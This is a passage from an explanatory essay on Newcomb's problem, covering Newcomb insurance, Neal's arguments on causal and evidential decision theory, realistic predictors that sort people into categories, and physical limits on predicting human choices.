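| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The name comes from the two middle rows, where the bet insures the chooser by making the total the same whatever the prediction was.

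The first row pays $50 less than the fourth in both columns, and the third pays $50 less than the second. A follower of CDT who could settle on a complete plan would therefore bet against the predictor. But once they have chosen their boxes, a bet that the predictor was right is worth 100 × R − 75 dollars, or $24 at R = 0.99. So they bet on the predictor and follow one of the two plans they would have rejected at the start.

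Ahmed uses this against a popular argument for two-boxing, that one-boxers could have done better whatever was in the box. In Newcomb insurance, followers of CDT could also have done better whatever the predictor predicted. So could followers of EDT, who take one box, bet that the predictor was right, and average $123 at R = 0.99. Ahmed accepts this, since he wants to show that the argument doesn't favour either theory.

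Schwarz replies in another blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, that people control only the choice they are making now. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could have done better if both had acted differently, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, someone choosing boxes can't also place the later bet, so separate good decisions can add up to a bad plan. Schwarz admits the result looks strange, because CDT gives one answer if the chooser picks the boxes and the bet together and the opposite answer if the bet comes a moment later.

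Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance by ordinary means, such as sorting people into groups. The difficulty comes from choosers who use CDT to compare complete plans:

1. Let p be the chooser's probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Taking one box and betting against the predictor is worth $75. Taking both boxes and betting against it is worth 200 × p − 25 dollars.
2. If the chooser leans towards one box, p rises above one half and taking both looks better. If they lean towards both, p falls and one box looks better. They go back and forth as Tereza did.
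3. Something must end the deliberation. Neal imagines a button that switches a display between "1" and "2", with the display becoming final at an unannounced moment. The chooser keeps pressing it, and the result is effectively random.
4. The two plans are equally good when p is one half. If the predictor can't foresee the final button press, its prediction will then be right half the time. But the problem requires it to be right more than three-quarters of the time.

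Stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could affect exactly when the chooser presses the button, so Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts could predict the result. If the predictor runs such a simulation, the chooser may be the simulation. Neal calculates that the best stable choice under CDT is then to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which is also the best choice under EDT. But Neal doubts that any simulation could be accurate enough, since the tiniest error might change the outcome.

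The argument is convincing for people who deliberate in this way. It doesn't apply to Schwarz's chooser, who expects to bet on the predictor and so has a stable reason to take one box. A predictor that sorts people into groups might do well if most of the population were choosers like Schwarz's or followers of EDT. Neal answers that the problem must also work for people who compare complete plans, because it is supposed to test how they reason.

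A chooser who wants the predictor to lose its bet can choose by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, then bet that the prediction was wrong. The bet earns an average of $25, about the same as betting on an accurate predictor. But the opaque box pays $100 only if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. A coin-tosser therefore averages $125 in total if the predictor always fills the box, $25 if it never does, and $75 if it guesses. A predictable one-boxer gets $123, which is better unless the predictor fills the coin-tosser's box at least 98 per cent of the time.

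### The driver who will not swerve

Some predictors lose because everyone knows how good they are. The political scientist Steven Brams described what he called a paradox of omniscience in the 1980s, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. The table ranks the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the chooser's rank first and the predictor's second:

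| | The predictor swerves | The predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| The chooser drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor foresees the chooser's move and responds in its own best interest. If it foresees the chooser swerving, it drives straight, and the chooser gets 2. If it foresees the chooser driving straight, it swerves to avoid a crash, and the chooser gets 4. A chooser who knows this drives straight, so the predictor gets its second-worst result even though it makes no mistake.

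As with Omega, a firm resolve is enough, because the predictor will detect it. An ordinary opponent would need to see proof, such as the chooser throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

The chooser's resolve is also stable, unlike Tereza's. Somebody who leans towards driving straight expects the predictor to swerve, which is a good reason to drive straight. Leaning towards swerving is just as stable, since the predictor will then drive straight. A follower of CDT could therefore settle on either choice, depending on their initial expectations, while a follower of EDT drives straight if the predictor is accurate enough.

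The worse a crash would be, the more accurate the predictor has to be for driving straight to be the chooser's better option. Suppose the chooser values winning at $100, both swerving at $0, being the only one to swerve at −$100 and a crash at −$10,000. A predictor that errs may drive straight at a chooser who isn't going to swerve. At R = 0.99, driving straight averages −$1 and swerving −$99. At R = 0.95, driving straight averages −$405 and swerving −$95. Driving straight is better only if R is above about 0.98, so it works against an excellent predictor but not a mediocre one.

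Refusing to swerve also works only if the predictor cares more about avoiding a crash than about winning, and is free to swerve. If the predictor has locked its own steering wheel and the chooser knows this, foresight no longer hurts the predictor, and the chooser has to swerve. The predictor could also keep its ability secret, since a chooser who doesn't know that the other driver can foresee a refusal has less reason to risk one.

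## Could anything predict people as well as Omega?

Newcomb's problem still works with a predictor much less accurate than the ones in these stories. EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the accuracy R is above 0.5005, and Aaronson told students that a predictor who was right 90 per cent of the time would still leave them with a paradox. A predictor might be right about 70 or 80 per cent of people by knowing how similar people have behaved, but to reach near-perfect accuracy, such as 0.9999, it also has to predict what people who are unlike the rest will do.

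This came up again in 2026, after the YouTube channel Veritasium covered the problem in its video *This Paradox Splits Smart People 50/50*. In March, one critic objected that it matters who is predicting. Another channel, Minute Physics, replied with its own video, *The Problem With Newcomb's Paradox*. A third critic, felipec, reports in *Recursive thinking, Newcomb's problem, and free will* that many people responded, especially two-boxers, none of whom changed their minds.

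The complaint is fair for anyone judging whether a predictor's record applies to them. A psychologist with a questionnaire and a machine that reads neurons might both be right nine times in ten, but they would probably be wrong about different people.

### Doubts that anyone could face the problem

Neal quotes three philosophers who doubted that Newcomb's problem could ever arise. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the story seems to require. José Luis Bermúdez (2018) was not sure that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he saw little point in inventing more and more elaborate explanations of the predictor's powers. He examined real situations that others had compared to Newcomb's problem and concluded that none of them qualified. Arif Ahmed, writing in 2014 about a predictor that is only 90 per cent accurate, called the situation science-fictional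 and said that it "never has faced and never will face any real person". The blog post *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (2026) is by a writer who was already convinced that the problem can't happen in real life.

Bermúdez ended by challenging defenders of the problem to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to believe that their choice was good evidence of what the predictor had done. Neal responds with a predictor that needs only today's technology.

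### Sorting people into categories

Like an insurer, the predictor sorts possible participants into categories, finds what fraction of each category takes one box, and predicts each new participant's choice from their category.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people belong to group A, where 5 per cent would take one box, and 20 per cent belong to group B, where 55 per cent would. A predictor that bets on the majority in each group is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it has to randomize. The best it can do is to predict one-boxing for everybody in group B and for a random 13.9 per cent of group A, which gives R = 0.77. The average payoffs are then roughly as follows:

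| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| One-boxers' average | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers' average | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers within each group. Yet one-boxers do far better overall, because most of them are in group B and most two-boxers are in group A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Two-boxers think the comparison within each group is what matters. One-boxers reply that people who don't know their group should look at the last column, because their choice is evidence of which group they are in.

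The randomizing lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 87 to 77 per cent, and it isn't needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing. If the predictor always predicts each group's majority choice, the box is full for 73 per cent of one-boxers and 11 per cent of two-boxers, a far larger gap than EDT requires.

More facts about each person should make the predictions better. Neal gives the example of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts like these make 16 categories. Height probably has little effect on how people reason, but it can still help predict their choices, for instance because shorter people are more likely to be women, who might choose differently from men. Twenty facts make more than a million categories, far too many to study one by one.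 A statistical model that considers the facts only in pairs would need just 231 numbers to describe how common the categories are and how their members choose.

The difficult part is finding out how people choose. Asking them isn't reliable, because people often act differently in a real situation from how they say they would in an imaginary one. Neal's predictor therefore has to lie to its first participants:

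1. It tells them that it has a certain accuracy, say 0.7, and backs this up with faked evidence, such as bribed witnesses who describe correct predictions.
2. It records how many people in each category take one box.
3. It calculates what accuracy those figures would allow.
4. If the claim was too high, it starts again with new people and a lower claim, until it finds a claim that it can live up to.

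Later participants hear a true claim. Neal admits that the search for such a claim could fail. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal sees little reason to expect this. A lower claim may persuade more people to take both boxes, but it needn't make them harder to predict.

### What the chooser may know

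R must also hold for the individual chooser, whichever act they choose. Neal works out when a rational person would believe that it does:

- Someone who knows their category and how the predictor treats it learns nothing more from their own choice. A member of group A who has seen the figures knows that the box is full with a probability of 13.9 per cent, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes.
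- Someone who doesn't know their category can know all the other figures, and R still applies to them exactly. This is hard to arrange if the categories depend on age or height, but easy if they depend on brain volume or a gene variant.
- Someone who knows their category but not how its members choose can treat their own choice as a clue. Suppose they start with no idea how people choose and then learn that R = 0.7. If there are two groups of equal size, the predictor's chance of being right about them is exactly 0.7. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, it is about 0.72 for a member of the larger group and 0.63 for a member of the smaller one.

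Many people, including some experts, don't know how others choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that he first thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90 per cent accurate by always predicting that. He later realized he was wrong about how people choose.

If someone has firm opinions about how others choose, the accuracy they should expect from the predictor can depend on their own choice. In Neal's most extreme example, a member of the smaller group should think that the predictor is 77 per cent likely to be right if they take one box and 29 per cent likely if they take both. By Neal's definition this is not a genuine Newcomb problem, because both figures should equal R. But EDT and CDT still give different answers. The box is full with a probability of 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, so under EDT one box is worth $769,000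 and both are worth $714,000.

### When a good record doesn't apply to you

People also know things about themselves that no predictor has data on. A predictor with a 90 per cent record might be right about 92 per cent of ordinary people but only half of an unusual 5 per cent of the population. If someone knows they are in that unusual group, the prediction is no better than a coin toss for them, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. With a record of 99.99 per cent, at most one person in 5,000 could have this reason to take both boxes.

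The philosophy student in Viger, Hefer and Viger's story has the opposite problem, because she is so typical that she can work out that her box is empty. Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that she has only just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence, and that her classmates keep their opinions of Newcomb's problem to themselves. If she sees herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what the oracle predicted. But if she thinks her old career sets her apart, the oracle's 99 per cent record with philosophy students may be irrelevant to her.

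Neal also calculates the effect of a private fact that the predictor doesn't use. Suppose that R = 0.7 overall, that the predictor uses two equal groups, and that one person in five shares some private characteristic, such as having read Nozick's paper. A chooser who starts with no idea how any of these people choose should put the predictor's chance of being right about their own choice at about 0.56 if they have the characteristic and 0.73 if they don't. Even 0.56 is high enough for EDT to recommend one box.

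Sometimes the private fact arises only while the chooser is deliberating. A chooser may think of a clever argument for two-boxing and doubt that anybody else in their category has thought of it. The predictor can discourage such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that apparently unusual traits are common within them.

Neal concedes that only an experiment could show whether real participants would believe the right things, and that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make one unlikely. So Ahmed may well be right that nobody will ever face the problem. But the design does answer the charge that the problem requires science fiction, and it provides most of the explanation Bermúdez asked for. The weakest part of that explanation is the chooser's private knowledge.

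### One prediction for everybody

Neal wants a realistic predictor mainly in order to argue that people should take both boxes when they face one. The argument begins with a simpler, "impersonal" problem:

1. The predictor estimates what proportion of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box.
2. If most would take one box, it fills the opaque box for every participant. Otherwise it leaves the box empty for every participant.
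3. It tells participants how large the majority is, say 80 per cent, but not which choice the majority makes.

A participant with no other information considers the two possibilities equally likely. If they also consider themselves typical, their taking one box is evidence that most people do the same. The probability of that rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, the same as in the ordinary problem with R = 0.8. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual.

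This time, though, either everyone finds a million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers therefore can't ask them why they aren't rich. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each person takes their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

A one-boxer can answer that we should compare cities. A city where most people take one box is far richer than a city where most people take both, and a participant should hope for evidence that they live in the richer one. This is true, but the predictor finished its survey before the participant chose, and taking one box does not make Toronto a one-boxing city. In the ordinary problem, the prediction is about the participant personally, which makes it easier to overlook that their choice cannot change it.

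Neal then returns to the ordinary problem with a story about a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, food and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but nobody knows how. It may have church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or restaurant orders. Neal argues that, whichever explanation is true, a chooser who knew all the details would take both boxes, just as a person who knew whether they had the smoking lesion would smoke. Since taking both boxes is better under every explanation, it is also better for a chooser who doesn't know which one is true. Neal suspects that people one-box because they can't picture so many possible causes at once.

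Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. The choice is evidence about the box only until the chooser learns the explanation. After that they face a different decision, so they can consistently choose differently. Anyone who insists that this sort of evidence matters only if the choice has an effect is assuming from the start that EDT is wrong.

To challenge this reply, Neal considers whether anybody should pay for the missing information. The philosopher John Pollock describes a predictor who relies on a gene, which the chooser can take a test for. Suppose the test costs $500 and is offered by chance after the predictor has filled the boxes. Someone who plans to take both boxes whatever the result should obviously save the $500. In the parallel case of a lesion that affects people's decision rules, Neal thinks EDT recommends paying to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking regardless,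 which looks irrational.

Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on what the chooser already believes. Suppose R = 0.8 and asking for the test is no evidence about the gene. A chooser who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty expects $500,500 if they buy the test, since they would take both boxes afterwards. They expect $800,000 from one-boxing without it, so they refuse the test. But a chooser who is already certain that they would otherwise take one box thinks the box is 80 per cent likely to be full. They expect $800,500 if they buy the test, so they pay. Neal's objection succeeds against this second chooser, who spends $500 on a result that cannot change what they do next.

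### How well do real predictors do?

Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants Newcomb's choice. They told them that a program from MIT had studied their answers to several dozen earlier questions, and that 92 per cent of one-boxers had found the prize, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. The program didn't exist, but as Neal points out, the researchers later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do worse with new people, because the researchers chose it using the same 40 participants' answers. The prize was also worth only about a dollar.

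The program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next did about as well with even less information. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a version that used letters such as G and H. If someone had just typed GGGH, the program checked which letter had usually followed that sequence before. Neuroscientists using a brain scanner have predicted, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press, but they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the neuroscientists left long gaps between presses to reduce the influence of earlier ones. Aaronson suggests testing the two methods against each other.

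An accuracy of 60 per cent would be enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, if the scanner's owner could also fill the boxes in time. In 2013 Slezak proposed building a predictor from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before people are aware of having decided. Neal objects that Newcomb's chooser must have time to think after the predictor has finished. People who press buttons in a laboratory also have no reason to prefer one button, whereas Newcomb's chooser may spend an hour weighing arguments.

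Researchers have also trained language models on records of human behaviour. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes one called Centaur, which learned from 160 psychological experiments. It matched human behaviour better than earlier cognitive models did, even on some tasks outside its training data.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about individuals more directly. Its model, Chiron, reads part of a person's record, such as questionnaire answers or online posts, and predicts answers the researchers have held back. Chiron's average accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 50.4 per cent, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for leading general-purpose models. The tests included people new to Chiron and four areas left out of its prediction training.

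Chiron's score is just above Newcomb's threshold of 50.05 per cent, but the two figures aren't comparable, because many of Chiron's questions have more than two possible answers. One asks how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes, on a ten-point scale, so a blind guess would be right only one time in ten. The score therefore shows skill, but we can't infer from it how often Chiron would correctly predict whether someone takes one box or two.

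A choice worth a million dollars may also be too unlike the training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained on the same kind of experiments as Centaur. Those experiments cover abstract laboratory tasks, and nobody has tested whether the models remain reliable when outcomes are more extreme than any in the data. These results make a moderately accurate predictor of Newcomb's choice plausible, but none of them shows accuracy close to 99 per cent.

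### What physics allows

If a predictor sorts people into ever narrower categories, each category eventually contains only one person, and there are no similar people whose choices it can count. If near-perfect prediction then requires simulating that person's thoughts, whether any being can achieve it depends partly on physics.

In 1974, Fredericks raised the problem of light signals that haven't reached the predictor yet. Suppose a chooser decides to watch a distant star for an hour and take both boxes if it flares. If the light from a flare is still on its way when Omega fills the box, Omega can't know about the flare, because no signal could have reached Earth sooner. Laplace's demon would know, but Omega can only learn about the universe from where it is. Omega can keep the star from affecting the choice by putting the chooser in a sealed room.

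It is harder to shield the chooser from every outside influence. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* gives the example of cosmic background radiation, which has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and causes some of the static on old television sets. Only somewhere like a deep mine would block it.

Such tiny events matter only if they can change a decision. They might do so through chaos, which makes small differences grow into large ones. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a photon and slightly shifts a few molecules near a channel in a neuron's wall. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person chooses differently. Chaos alone is only a practical obstacle, because in classical physics Omega could always foresee more by measuring the brain more precisely.

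Quantum physics sets a firmer limit. The no-cloning theorem shows that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. If a quantum penny like Picard's is in the state (a, b), two pennies in that state would have the joint state (a², ab, ab, b²). But quantum operations can only add up the original numbers in fixed proportions. They can't multiply a by b, so no operation turns one unknown penny into two. Looking at the penny doesn't help, because it shows only heads or tails and the rest of the information is lost. If a choice depends on states like this, Omega can't make a perfect copy of the chooser's brain and see what it does.

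Aaronson's 2005 reply to a blog reader assumed a predictor who knew the brain's quantum state. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* raises the possibility that no predictor could learn that state. A predictor could then not work out even the probability of each choice, which it could do for a quantum coin. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. For example, almost everybody would agree on the odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even in three weeks, but there are no agreed odds that humans will make contact with aliens within 500 years. Some human choices could be uncertain in the same way as contact with aliens. Aaronson offers the idea as a possibility to investigate and says he remains sceptical of it.

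Omega may not need to know a brain in such detail. Aaronson agreed with a student's suggestion that limited data would probably be enough to predict people very well most of the time. A choice might depend only on large-scale features, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, which a predictor could presumably copy, and then no-cloning would be irrelevant. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of the apparent randomness in neurons comes from quantum events, or whether such an event would take seconds, hours or days to affect what a person does. If it takes days, Omega can examine the chooser an hour before the choice and ignore the photons that arrive in between.

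A chooser that runs on an ordinary digital computer lacks this protection. Neal notes that a predictor could copy the program and its artificial surroundings, run the copy on a faster machine and predict the choice perfectly.

Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle simulate most people closely, but that for some people the slightest inaccuracy in the simulation would lead to a different choice. If such people are rare, Omega could be right 99 times in 100 even if it couldn't predict their choices at all. A chooser couldn't tell from Omega's record whether they were one of these people.
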